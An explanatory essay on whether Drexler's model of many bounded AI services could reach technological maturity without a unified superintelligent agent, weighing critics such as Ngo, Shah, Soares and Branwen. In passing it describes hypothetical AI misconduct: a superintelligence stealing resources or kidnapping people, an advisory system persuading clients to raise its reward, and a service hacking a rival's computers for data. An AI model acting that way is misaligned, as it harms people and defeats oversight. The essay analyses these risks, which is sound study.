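# Could comprehensive AI services reach technological maturity without a unified superintelligent agent?

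## What is being claimed, and what would count as technological maturity?

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which many separate systems, each doing a limited job, together cover every task people might want done. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered it as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single artificial mind, far more capable than any human, that pursues goals in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier given the name technological maturity to the state of a civilisation that can do nearly everything the laws of nature permit. The question is whether a civilisation could reach that state, or at least get far enough to settle other stars, with AI systems that only ever do limited jobs.

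### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the text in another language. Knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering improves translation, so the best possible translation system might know an enormous amount about the world. Drexler argues that training it for quality and efficiency would still concentrate its computation on translating. Such a system could be superintelligent-level, meaning far better than the best humans at its task, without having any plans.

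A unified agent is a single AI system that plans over long periods, acts in the world toward open-ended goals and combines its abilities in one decision-maker. Suppose the owners of a shipping firm tell an AI system to make the firm succeed over the next forty years. The instruction sets no budget or end point. The system has to decide what success means, whether to buy ships or rival firms, which research to fund and which officials to lobby, and it has to revise these decisions as the world changes. The firm could instead buy demand forecasts, hull designs and draft contracts from separate services, one job at a time, while its board chose among them.

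Drexler's model includes many agents, and one of its services is developing stable, task-oriented ones, so the word "agent" does not mark the boundary by itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that a technology base is not in itself an agent, but that agents are among its products. A system that spends two days repairing a program and then stops is therefore a service, however independently it worked during that time.

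This definition can be stretched too far. "Build a starship within two hundred years, for at most a tenth of world output" has a result, a deadline and a budget, but a system that took on the whole job would effectively be a unified agent. If jobs of that size counted as services, it would be trivially true that services could do anything an agent could. The claim worth testing is about jobs that are small relative to the whole enterprise, where no single system chooses what to attempt next.

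Much confusion comes from treating breadth, autonomy and unity as the same property. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy is how long and how freely it acts before someone has to approve the next step. Unity means that one decision-maker holds the abilities and directs them toward one set of goals. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A robot vacuum cleaner runs unattended but does only one task. A large university works in almost every field and mostly governs itself, but nobody in it commands all that knowledge or directs it toward a single goal. Drexler likewise argues that a machine system composed of rational agents need not behave as one rational agent.

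Foundation models make the distinction harder to apply. A foundation model is one large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and thousands of copies can work on thousands of jobs at once. Copies that share their training need not share a plan, even though having so much breadth in one model makes them look unified. Whether they form one decision-maker depends on what passes between them from job to job. Drexler's later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the services model to large language models and other foundation models, and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

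### What Drexler argues, and what goes beyond it

Drexler concludes that AI development points toward "asymptotically comprehensive, superintelligent-level AI services". "Asymptotically" means that coverage approaches every task, with no particular date on which it becomes complete. The range of services keeps growing because developing new services is itself one of the services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, summarizes the reasoning. Research and development consists of tasks to automate. Automating the tasks of AI research leads to recursive technology improvement, in which better AI helps to produce better AI, and this leads to comprehensive services. In the slides, comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

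The argument in the abstract and introduction of *Reframing Superintelligence* does not extend to technological maturity, so anyone who claims that AI services could reach it has to add a step and defend it separately.

Getting from the automation of all human tasks to technological maturity is a further step. Drexler starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks. The slides add "(and more)", which may matter a good deal, since the road to maturity could include research tasks that no human has ever performed. Competence at research also doesn't determine what research will find, or how soon. Even the best possible researchers can't make a compound that chemistry forbids, and they still have to wait for equipment such as particle accelerators to be built.

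In another respect, the extended claim is weaker than Drexler's position. Drexler holds that unified agents are unnecessary for general AI capabilities, that they would add no unique and substantial value, and that high-level services would probably come before them. Only the claim that they are unnecessary matters for reaching maturity. Services would be sufficient if they reached maturity at all, even if a unified agent would do so in half the time and at a tenth of the cost.

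### Technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom (2024) returned to the idea in *Deep Utopia* to ask what would give life meaning once nobody's work was needed. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation's technologies to include ones that reverse ageing, enhance thought, create sensory experiences to order, and precisely control mood, motivation and personality. Human nature, in Bostrom's phrase, becomes "entirely malleable". *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book for general readers, highlights the term "autopotency" for people's power to modify themselves and their inner states, and notes that some limits on what is possible would remain.

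One of these demanding items is loading skills directly into a brain, so that a person could acquire a language without studying it. Johnathan Bi, interviewing Bostrom, recalled that the book ranks this among the technologies that might be hardest to create, because it would mean reading and changing billions or even trillions of synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

Technological maturity is defined by what is feasible, so it depends on the laws of nature, and nobody knows how far off it is. An article on the book in The Independent described the mature future as possibly "years or millennia away". A civilisation might even have trouble telling whether it had reached maturity. If its scientists invented nothing new for ten thousand years, they could have reached the limit of what is possible or got stuck well below it, and the two might look much the same to them.

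The definition also complicates the question. If a unified superintelligent agent is feasible, then a civilisation close to the maximum of feasible capability knows how to build one. "Maturity without a unified superintelligence" must therefore mean that the civilisation reaches maturity without having built or used such an agent, and perhaps never builds one afterwards. *Deep Utopia* does not settle whether that is possible, since Bostrom starts by supposing that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, and asks what comes next.

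Drexler's model includes something like this situation. He expects self-modifying agents to become easier to build as services improve, but also less useful, because the world will already have general capabilities at a superintelligent level. On that view, the ability to build a unified agent would emerge as a by-product well before maturity, and leaving it unused would be a matter of choice and policy. A services-only civilisation would therefore have to keep making that choice until it reached maturity.

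The inclusion of economic productivity in Bostrom's definition raises a subtler problem. If a unified agent would run an economy far better than any collection of services could, then a civilisation that knew how to build every technology but chose not to build such an agent would fall short of maturity. The definition allows some shortfall, since it only requires productivity "close to" the maximum. Whether that allowance is enough depends on how large the unified agent's advantage would be, which the definition doesn't settle and which needs a separate argument.

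### The lower threshold

A more modest target, space-expansion technology, avoids much of this trouble. This is the technology a civilisation needs to settle other star systems and galaxies. It requires machinery that can cross interstellar distances and build an industry on arrival, but not the ability to rewrite personalities or run an economy at the greatest possible efficiency. A civilisation could therefore have it and still be far from technological maturity. The definitional puzzle also doesn't arise, because being able to reach another star doesn't imply knowing how to build a superintelligent agent.

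The lower threshold matters in itself because so much of what a civilisation could ever have lies outside its home system. A reader's review on Goodreads (2024) reports two rough estimates from *Deep Utopia* of how much life could exist if it spread through the galaxies: 10^43 human lives if people keep their biological form, and 10^58 if civilisation is arranged for emulations, which are human minds running on computers. Expansion makes the smaller number possible, but the further factor of 10^15 depends on emulation technology, which a spacefaring civilisation might not have. A civilisation could therefore gain a great deal by crossing the lower threshold and still be unable to achieve most of the larger estimate.

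### Slowing down and levelling off

A slowdown, in which progress continues at a falling rate, is different from a plateau, in which progress approaches a fixed ceiling that it never passes. Economists have found signs that new ideas take more and more research to produce. A sceptic who concludes from this that a civilisation limited to services would stop advancing before reaching technological maturity is confusing the two.

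The difference can determine whether a civilisation ever expands into space. Suppose one civilisation's technology gains 1 unit in the first century, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth, and so on. The gains keep shrinking, but their total eventually passes any given level. Suppose a second civilisation's gains halve each century (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on). The two civilisations make identical gains for the first two centuries, but the second's total never reaches 2. If space expansion needs a level of 3, only the first civilisation gets there, in its eleventh century.

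The slowdown matters too. On the same arithmetic, a technology at level 10 would arrive in century 12,367, more than a million years after the start. A civilisation can fail to reach a given level because its progress has a ceiling below that level, or because its progress has no ceiling but is so slow that the civilisation ends first.

Technological maturity is a plateau, since it lies close to a maximum. If the definition makes sense, progress on every successful path eventually levels off. The worry is that progress through AI services would level off too early, below maturity or even below what space expansion requires.

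### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for services runs as follows.

1. AI services can perform every task in research and engineering, including tasks that are beyond human researchers.
2. People and coordinating services can combine the results into projects as large and as long as the work requires, without handing the whole to a unified agent.
3. Research continues to yield: further effort goes on producing new technology, even if each advance costs more than the last.
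4. The needed technology lies within reach, in the sense that the total effort it demands is no more than such a civilisation could muster.
5. There is time: the civilisation survives, keeps up its research and goes on doing without a unified agent until the work is done.

Therefore a civilisation limited to services could reach the technology in question.

"The technology in question" can mean either full technological maturity or space expansion, and every premise is easier to defend for space expansion. The conclusion is that this path is possible, not that anyone will or should choose it.

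The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a 59 per cent chance. But the premises are not really independent. A civilisation with a very long future can succeed even if research is slow, and one whose services are extremely productive may need much less time. Strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another, unless research hits a hard limit below the target that more time would not overcome.

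Only some of the premises are specific to services. Whether services can do the tasks and whether anyone can combine the results depend on this way of organising intelligence. But a unified agent would also depend on research continuing to produce advances. If physics permits no practical way of travelling between stars, a superintelligent agent couldn't do it either. Falling returns to research therefore count against services specifically only if a unified agent would get more out of the same effort or could keep it up for longer.

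## How could AI services do research and engineering without a unified agent?

The case that AI services could do all of research and engineering begins with a three-line argument in Drexler's 2019 report. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
2. The AI research tasks that people still do are human tasks.
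3. Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, step by step.

The argument is valid and the second line is close to a truism, so the conclusion depends on the first line, which Drexler assumes with the words "By hypothesis". This was reasonable for his original readers, because many of them expected a superintelligent agent to outdo people at everything and so had already accepted that AI could automate every human task. But someone who doubts that a machine will ever find the next theory of gravity will find no reason here to reconsider.

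The first line also doesn't specify what kind of AI would do the automating. All three lines would still be true if one superintelligent agent ran every laboratory, so Drexler needs further arguments to show that separate systems could do the work.

Drexler's examples in 2019 were modest. Researchers had written programs that searched for better neural network designs, better training settings and better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors. People still had to decide what each program would search through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But he thought partial automation would still matter because it would let researchers test and combine their ideas much faster. The trend has continued. According to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic Institute summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation,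 engineers at the AI company Anthropic now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though no AI system yet designs its own successor unaided.

### Improvement spread across many systems

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured a single system rewriting itself. Drexler describes an intelligence explosion without such a system. He points out that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything.

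Suppose one AI system searches for better training methods, another designs chips, and another writes tests that expose the weaknesses of new models. The search finds a method that halves the computation needed for training. Developers use it to train a better chip designer, and the new chips speed up every system that runs on them, including the search for training methods. Drexler describes this kind of process with the phrase "stable systems build stable systems". Each system stays fixed until developers replace it, and the improvements accumulate in the methods, chips and tests that all of them share.

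Drexler also gives a reason to expect this arrangement to come before any self-improving agent. A system that could rewrite itself would have to be good at building AI systems, and its developers could immediately use that skill for ordinary development work, without making an agent that modifies its own code. In his 2018 talk, he predicted that developers would "pounce" on any advance in general learning techniques and use it to widen the range of services.

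Drexler also thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build than an automated AI laboratory. The agent must contain everything the laboratory contains, since putting the parts inside one system doesn't make them simpler, and it must also bind them tightly together and act independently. This argument has held up less well, because large language models have put programming, mathematics and experimental design into single networks. Combining many skills in one system has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2019. The weaker point that research needs no permanent decision-maker still holds, even when one model supplies all the skills.

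Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace of this kind of improvement. But the pace depends on how much each round of research yields, which the structure of the loop doesn't determine.

### Making new services on demand

Drexler counts developing new services as a service itself, because any fixed list, however long, would fail when someone wanted something new. A development service works out what the client wants, designs and trains a system, tests it, releases it, and upgrades it as users report problems. No single service needs every ability, as long as the collection can keep adding new ones. Drexler describes this open-ended capacity as a pool of functions rather than a thing or an agent.

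Development services develop one another, so people only have to supply the first ones. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite". For example, a service that writes software can write a better tool for the service that trains models, which can then train a better model for writing software.

Finding the right service among millions is a problem of its own, and here Drexler borrows a technique from machine learning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as a sentence, a picture or a product, in such a way that similar items get similar lists. He proposes to give every task and every service an embedding in the same space and to send each task to the services nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

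similarity = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Here q is the request's list, s is a service's list, q · s is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |s| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs, if the lists have many entries. With lists of only two numbers, a request at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a service at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a service at (1, 0), so the job goes to the first service. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers. The method works on a large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds on a single processor, and notes that the Chinese retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

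He pictures the services as tiles that cover the space of tasks. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, adapting a neighbouring service takes the fewest resources. If that fails, a more general learning system can train a new service for the job, though the first use then requires extra data, computation and time. The next fallback is to use AI research systems, which are slower and need still more resources, to look for new architectures, training algorithms and data sets.

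How far this would carry over to science is unclear. A shop can tolerate poor matches because a bad recommendation does little harm, and millions of purchases show which matches work. A research task that nobody has attempted has no such record, and small differences between tasks can determine whether a service works. A model that predicts the strength of steel at room temperature may be useless at 700 °C, even though descriptions of the two tasks look much alike. Drexler says the picture of tiles would remain useful even if some other way of matching tasks to services proved better.

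Another way to coordinate services has become common. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes systems in which one model directs a set of specialised agents. A directing model can split up a request and check the results, which a calculation of distance can't do. It also centralises more of the decisions, and critics doubt that services coordinated this way could match a unified agent without becoming one.

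Drexler expects specialists because human organisations already depend on them. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so people learn them in parallel and a manager needs only a limited grasp of each. He found a similar pattern in a 2017 translation system, in which one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The small networks specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them subjects, and the design allowed a model about a thousand times larger for little extra computation. But researchers had trained those networks together as parts of one model. The example is therefore good evidence that dividing labour helps, but much weaker evidence that the labour has to be divided between separate services.

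### Learning apart from doing

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence to argue that a research programme lasting decades doesn't need a researcher who lasts as long. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans the two go together, but an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate them by freezing a trained system before releasing it, and the released version can do its job without learning anything more.

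Learning can then be centralised, drawing on the experience of every copy. With N copies, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the cost of training. In Drexler's example, a self-driving car that learned only from its own journeys could never compete with one whose maker had learned from the whole fleet. Similarly, a thousand automated laboratories that pooled their results would gather as much data in about nine hours as one laboratory gathers in a year. Records and successive versions of the software would provide continuity for the programme, so no individual system would need to have a long memory or stay in use for long.

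The arithmetic works only for experience that can be divided into separate pieces, so a thousand laboratories can't complete a year-long ageing test in nine hours. Developers also choose whether to separate a system's learning from its work. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a summary of Drexler's report, objected that a trained system may still learn or plan while it works, for instance if it can store notes in an external memory. Such a system can still count as a service as long as its job comes to an end, but its developers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way throughout the job.

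### Three roles for people

If people have to approve every step, fast research systems will spend most of their time waiting. In response, Drexler distinguishes participation (doing a step of the research oneself), guidance (setting objectives and judging results) and monitoring (watching for danger and intervening when it appears). Participation can slow the work down, because the next step may have to wait for a person to finish. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring need not, since people can do both alongside the research without holding up each step.

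People guide the loop by judging how well new components perform in applications. This feedback helps train the research systems or direct computing power toward productive lines of work. Research can continue while people deliberate. Monitors track information flow, resource use and the abilities of the finished components.

This reasoning is about basic AI research, which Drexler separates from applications. He thinks the search for new training algorithms can run quickly with little human involvement, because an algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds a product with it. Applications affect the world directly, and he expects many of them to need repeated rounds of development with people closely involved.

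Monitoring causes no delay until the monitors find a dangerous line of work and halt it. If the loop completes a thousand rounds between inspections, the inspectors may learn of a problem a thousand rounds late. Basic research also stays harmless only if developers can confine the research systems, even though these systems need computers and sometimes network access to work.

A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only algorithms, while much of the work remaining before technological maturity involves physical things such as metals, fuels, reactors and living cells. Experiments on these act on the world, so they fall on the slower side of Drexler's distinction. Fast, unattended AI research could produce excellent tools for this work, but using them would still take people, equipment and time.

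### Designing a rocket-engine alloy

Drexler describes the division of labour in most detail for engineering design. He deliberately chose a hard case, since a good design system has to model the world, make plans and talk to people about them, abilities that writers on AI risk have feared in a superintelligent agent. The example below applies his scheme to a fictional new alloy, with fictional numbers, for the combustion chamber of a reusable rocket engine. The laboratory and the critics in the example come from other parts of his report.

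| Step | Who or what does it | What bounds it | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A dialogue service | It stops when the engineers approve a description | The engineers' replies |
| Specification | A service that writes technical requirements | It produces a document and cannot order anything | The engineers' replies |
| Generating and simulating candidates | Design and simulation services | A fixed computing budget and a shortlist of 200 recipes | Computation |
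| Filling a gap | A development service | One new prediction model, which must pass tests | Computation, or experiment if data are missing |
| Laboratory tests | A robotic laboratory service | One laboratory, a set number of samples and a list of permitted materials | Physical experiment |
| Criticism | Several competing review services | One report each | Computation |
| Choice | The engineers and their managers | The company's budget and the law | Human deliberation |

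The engineers first tell the dialogue service that they want a chamber that will last a hundred flights. The service asks about what they left out, such as whether they would accept a heavier chamber and whether the alloy may contain beryllium, whose dust is poisonous. In Drexler's scheme, models that predict human approval and disapproval help such a service raise concerns that its clients forgot to mention. Another service turns the description into requirements that a computer can check, such as a minimum strength at 700 °C, a minimum rate of heat conduction and a list of banned elements. If the requirements conflict, the engineers decide how to resolve the conflict.

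The core of the process is a loop that generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the requirements. Ten elements mixed in steps of one per cent allow about 4.3 trillion recipes, even before heat treatment is varied, which is too many to simulate them all. The design service starts from a library of earlier designs, which Drexler includes so that each project can build on previous results, and uses most of its computing time on variations of the promising ones.

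Now suppose that no existing service can predict how hot, oxygen-rich gas attacks the boundaries between the grains of the metal. A development service could train a model to fill this gap. If the library holds enough measurements, the job takes only computing time. If nobody has made the measurements, a laboratory has to make them first. Services can therefore fill gaps on demand fastest where data already exist, which is often not the case at the frontier of research.

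The laboratory service melts and casts the 200 alloys, heats the samples and pulls them until they break. Some of this takes minutes, but measuring how far the metal stretches over 1,000 hours under load takes six weeks, however clever the system that ordered the test. With enough rigs, the service can test all 200 alloys at the same time, but extra rigs don't make each test shorter. Engineers can make the metal stretch faster by raising the temperature, but the hotter metal may fail in a different way from the metal in the engine.

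Suppose a human team would need 100 weeks for a project: 60 weeks of thinking, calculating and writing, and four ten-week rounds of experiments. Services that did the desk work a thousand times faster would finish in just over 40 weeks, only two and a half times as fast as the human team. If better simulation also let them succeed after a single round of experiments, they would finish in just over ten weeks, almost ten times as fast as the team. Once the desk work is this fast, most of the further gain comes from needing fewer experiments. A unified agent would also have to wait for experiments to run, so to beat the services by much, it would have to choose its experiments better or build better equipment.

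Before the engineers see the results, several review services look for faults in them. Drexler wants critics with different training and information, since any one of them could expose a misleading proposal. He argues that many diverse critics with no memory of earlier cases would find it hard to collude. Copies of one foundation model would share its blind spots, so a company would do better to use models from different developers.

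The engineers then choose among three finalists: the strongest alloy, the cheapest and the easiest to manufacture. Drexler warns that if developers reward an advisory system for the results its advice produces, they also reward it for persuading the client. He proposes scoring advice by how well things would go if the client followed it. If p is the probability that the engineers adopt an alloy and v is its expected value if they do, a score of p × v rewards persuasion. For an alloy with v = 10, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 5 to 9. A score of v alone is 10 either way, so the system gains nothing by persuading them. Drexler cautions that competition could undermine this approach, because clients may prefer advisers who tell them what they want to hear.

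Drexler's main reason for expecting the design service to stick to its job, rather than, for example, hack a rival's computers for test data, is that strong optimisation narrows a system. Making a racing car faster doesn't help it carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, training an AI system to do one task well and efficiently tends to strip out computation that doesn't serve the task. Optimisation has this effect only if the goal is limited and developers penalise both the use of resources and effects outside the task. If they rewarded the service only for the strength of its alloys, stolen data might well help it earn that reward.

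Drexler also relied on each system having limited knowledge and skills. A system can't use information it never received, and he expected a translation system, for example, to reliably lack the skill to steer a vehicle. Foundation models have undermined that expectation, since the same model may now translate, prove theorems and write software. In a project like this one, the bounds would have to come more from budgets, permissions and limits on access to other computers than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

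### Agents as products

The laboratory service in this example is an agent in the everyday sense, because it perceives, plans and acts, perhaps for weeks at a stretch. Drexler accepts this because his model includes stable agents with limited tasks. He also expects a service that coordinates all the others behind one seamless interface. That service might seem to a customer like a single, well-behaved general intelligence.

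Drexler argues that unified agents offer "no compelling value". People want particular results from AI, he says, such as a spacecraft design, a proof or care for a patient, and services can supply each of these. Military and economic competition therefore don't in themselves create an incentive to build a unified agent. Drexler doesn't say that such agents are impossible, and he thinks scientific curiosity and old ambitions will probably lead someone to build one unless others actively prevent it.

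In one passage he comes close to making services sufficient by definition. He writes that anyone who thinks an agent could do something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible or incoherent. A critic can reject the model, because defining "comprehensive" to cover every task doesn't show that anyone can build such a collection of services, or that it would work as well as a single agent. Shah accepts that services will probably come first, but still expects a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one, because systems that learn a whole task from end to end have tended to beat systems that engineers assembled from parts.

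## Could a collection of services do everything a single agent could?

Most critics of Drexler's model accept that AI services could do individual jobs extremely well, but doubt that thousands of such jobs would add up to what a unified agent could achieve. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. He thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a superhuman agent. But he expected agents to overtake services eventually, because an agent would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving itself.

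### Fitting the pieces together

Ngo's example of work that is hard to divide among services was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he needed to keep it in mind most of the time as he wrote, even as it kept changing. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding one high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would convey it to another that wrote essays.

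Ngo accepted that AI systems could have parts, but he objected to requiring that people assign each part its job, or at least understand what the parts do and how they communicate. He argued that because researchers don't know how the best internal structures work, systems that develop their own structure during training will outperform systems that people can understand. Drexler can't simply drop the requirement, because if any component that did useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be a service and a human being would be a collection of services.

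Even where the work can be divided, separate services might be wasteful. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so Ngo expected it to be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that could also learn new tasks quickly. Foundation models largely support his view about shared faculties, but copies of one model can still work on separate, bounded jobs.

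Someone or something also has to combine the services. An overseer that could combine them for any new task would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning skill. Ngo thought it would probably also have to work for arbitrarily long periods to carry out complex plans. Such an overseer would be a unified agent that used the services as tools.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection in 2022, in an imagined exchange with Drexler. He expected that in any attempt to split AI into separate services, either the services would miss "the heart of intelligence" and make little difference to the world, or one of them would end up with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling a superintelligent agent.

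Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and Shah, answering for Drexler, said the same. Ngo wrote that, in that case, the real disagreement is about how well such an overseer could compete.

Medical research suggests how the overseer's role might be divided. Soares once gave the example of a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replied that medical research consists of many tasks. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model living systems. Others manage projects, allocate money or review rival proposals, while regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups watch over the work. No single person directs the whole effort. Services could take over much of it piece by piece. One service could compare this year's grant proposals, for example, while another checked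 whether last year's projects had met their targets. Each would deliver a report and stop, and the next round would start from the records.

The example shows that people can divide the overseer's job, because they already have, but not that dividing it is the best way to do it. Nobody can read every paper on cancer, so medicine would have had to divide the work even if a single overseer would have been far better.

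Drexler also thinks the problem looks harder than it is when people start from the idea of a single mind. They then ask how to divide a complete mind into parts, whereas developers join parts that already work. This is a fair description of engineering, but someone still has to notice the gaps between the parts.

Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how large the indivisible pieces of a long research programme are. Ngo's essay may have been one such piece, but a single service could do all the thinking and writing for an essay. Andrew Wiles worked mostly alone for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. A service that did equivalent work and then stopped would still have done a bounded job. Services can handle work that can't be divided, as long as each piece is small compared with the whole programme.

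Engineering programmes often meet this condition. The teams that design a starship's engine, radiation shield and life-support system can agree on limits for mass, power and heat and then work separately. If the shield turns out twice as heavy as planned, they have to renegotiate those limits, but they don't all have to become experts on shielding. A new science is harder to divide, because nobody knows in advance what the parts are. For example, nobody could have commissioned separate studies of the forms of energy before physicists had the concept of energy.

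Shah compared the services model to iterated amplification, a proposed way of training AI in which a system splits a hard question into easier ones and copies of the system answer those, splitting them further where necessary. The method fails if the hard question can't be split. Ngo thought his objection probably applied to amplification too, but less strongly, because people don't need to understand the intermediate questions. If services also divided work in ways people couldn't follow, they could probably do more of it, but people would find it harder to check what they were doing.

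A civilisation could still reach technological maturity if, as Soares predicts, one service ends up with general intelligence. General intelligence is a matter of breadth, and a broad system can do bounded jobs, though it might not keep to them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems tend to become more driven and agent-like. If so, services powerful enough for the hardest research would become agents, and the civilisation would stop being limited to services before it reached maturity. Soares's objection then amounts to saying that no service can be both capable enough for this research and bounded enough to remain a service. He was giving quick reactions to many research plans and didn't try to argue for this in full.

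Wei Dai, another critic, asked in reply to Shah why people wouldn't build an agent out of services as soon as they could. This presupposes that the services already have most of the abilities an agent needs, so it is a reason to doubt that people would keep to services, not that services would be capable enough.

### Better results, or only faster ones?

Even if services can cover every part of a research programme, a unified agent might do the research better. Shah expected this because of the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns to turn raw input into the final result. Engineers used to build speech recognisers from separate components for picking out sounds, matching them to words and judging which sentences were likely. An end-to-end recogniser learns to turn recordings directly into text. Shah observed that end-to-end training had already won in computer vision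 and language processing and seemed to be winning in robotics. However, he expected systems structured as separate components to arrive first, partly because they need less computation.

Drexler replies that a general system has no single goal to train towards. A system that drives cars, holds conversations and does AI research has many, and he doubts that one undivided training process is the best way to learn them all. Training for only one task can also leave gaps. A driving system trained only on roads might never have encountered a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A system for theoretical physics might struggle to discover mathematics that a mathematical service could supply. The success of foundation models counts against his doubt about undivided training, but a physics system can still benefit from using a separate mathematical one.

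Shah's evidence also comes from tasks that give quick feedback. A network can label millions of pictures and learn at once which ones it got wrong. Nobody can train a system this way to run a two-hundred-year research programme, because each attempt would take that long. Simulated programmes would be faster, but a simulation can't reveal physical laws that its makers left out. The evidence that end-to-end training is better is therefore strongest for short tasks, which services can also learn end to end, and weakest for directing long-term research, where critics expect a unified agent to do best. An agent might still carry over skills from short projects to long ones, as people do.

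Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that freedom to act makes an AI system more intelligent. The essay contrasts agents with tool AIs, which only give people information to act on, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on each problem and which experiment to run next.

These choices can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,024 °C, above which an alloy is too weak to use. Testing at every degree would take about a thousand samples. A system that uses each result to choose the next test can start at 512 °C, rule out half the range, and repeat, finding the answer to within one degree in ten tests. In favourable cases like this one, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly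 log(1/ε), so the saving grows as the required precision increases.

Branwen's other examples concern learning by doing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games. It rose from professional to superhuman level only when it began playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained. Similarly, a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would never learn to pick anything up. It would learn if it could also try movements and improve on the ones that came closest.

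This is a strong case against limiting AI to answering questions, but Drexler's services also include agents with bounded tasks. The system in the alloy example chooses ten tests and stops. AlphaGo's self-play had a fixed set of rules and a clear way to score each game. Services can therefore have most of the advantages that Branwen describes. The unified agent's remaining advantage is the freedom to decide, over decades, which problems to work on.

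That freedom may matter less than it seems. In one of Branwen's examples, from queueing theory, people choose two queues at random and join the shorter one. Their longest waits are much shorter than if they had each joined one queue at random, and comparing three or more queues adds little. Research differs from queueing, but the example shows that a little choice can bring most of the benefit.

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so everything a tool can do is also open to the agent. In symbols, if T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set of things an agent can do, and V(x) is the value of doing x, then

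max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

Adding options can't make the best one worse. Branwen adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A similar argument applies to services, because an ideal unified agent could divide its work into bounded jobs whenever that was best. But the inequality is "≥", so the agent and the services may perform equally well. It doesn't establish how large any difference would be, or that there are technologies only an agent could produce. Branwen also acknowledges that systems with this much freedom are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

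The more practical objection is that people slow the work down. If a person takes up half the time a stock-trading system needs to reach a decision, improving the rest of the system can never make it more than twice as fast. Ngo expected the pressure to remove people to reach the top of companies, arguing that there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. Drexler replies that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from, and that strategy seldom needs instant decisions. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for an immediate response to an attack.

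Waiting for people to make decisions needn't seriously delay a civilisation trying to reach technological maturity. If a research programme required 400 major decisions and people took a week over each, the decisions would add less than eight years. That is little for a programme lasting centuries, but it could be enough to lose a race against a rival.

People can also make the decisions worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the human players left most of the play to the programs, but still helped a great deal by choosing among their suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is unusually favourable to the machine because everyone agrees on what counts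 as winning. People who direct research also have to decide what they want from it, which they can't work out from a score.

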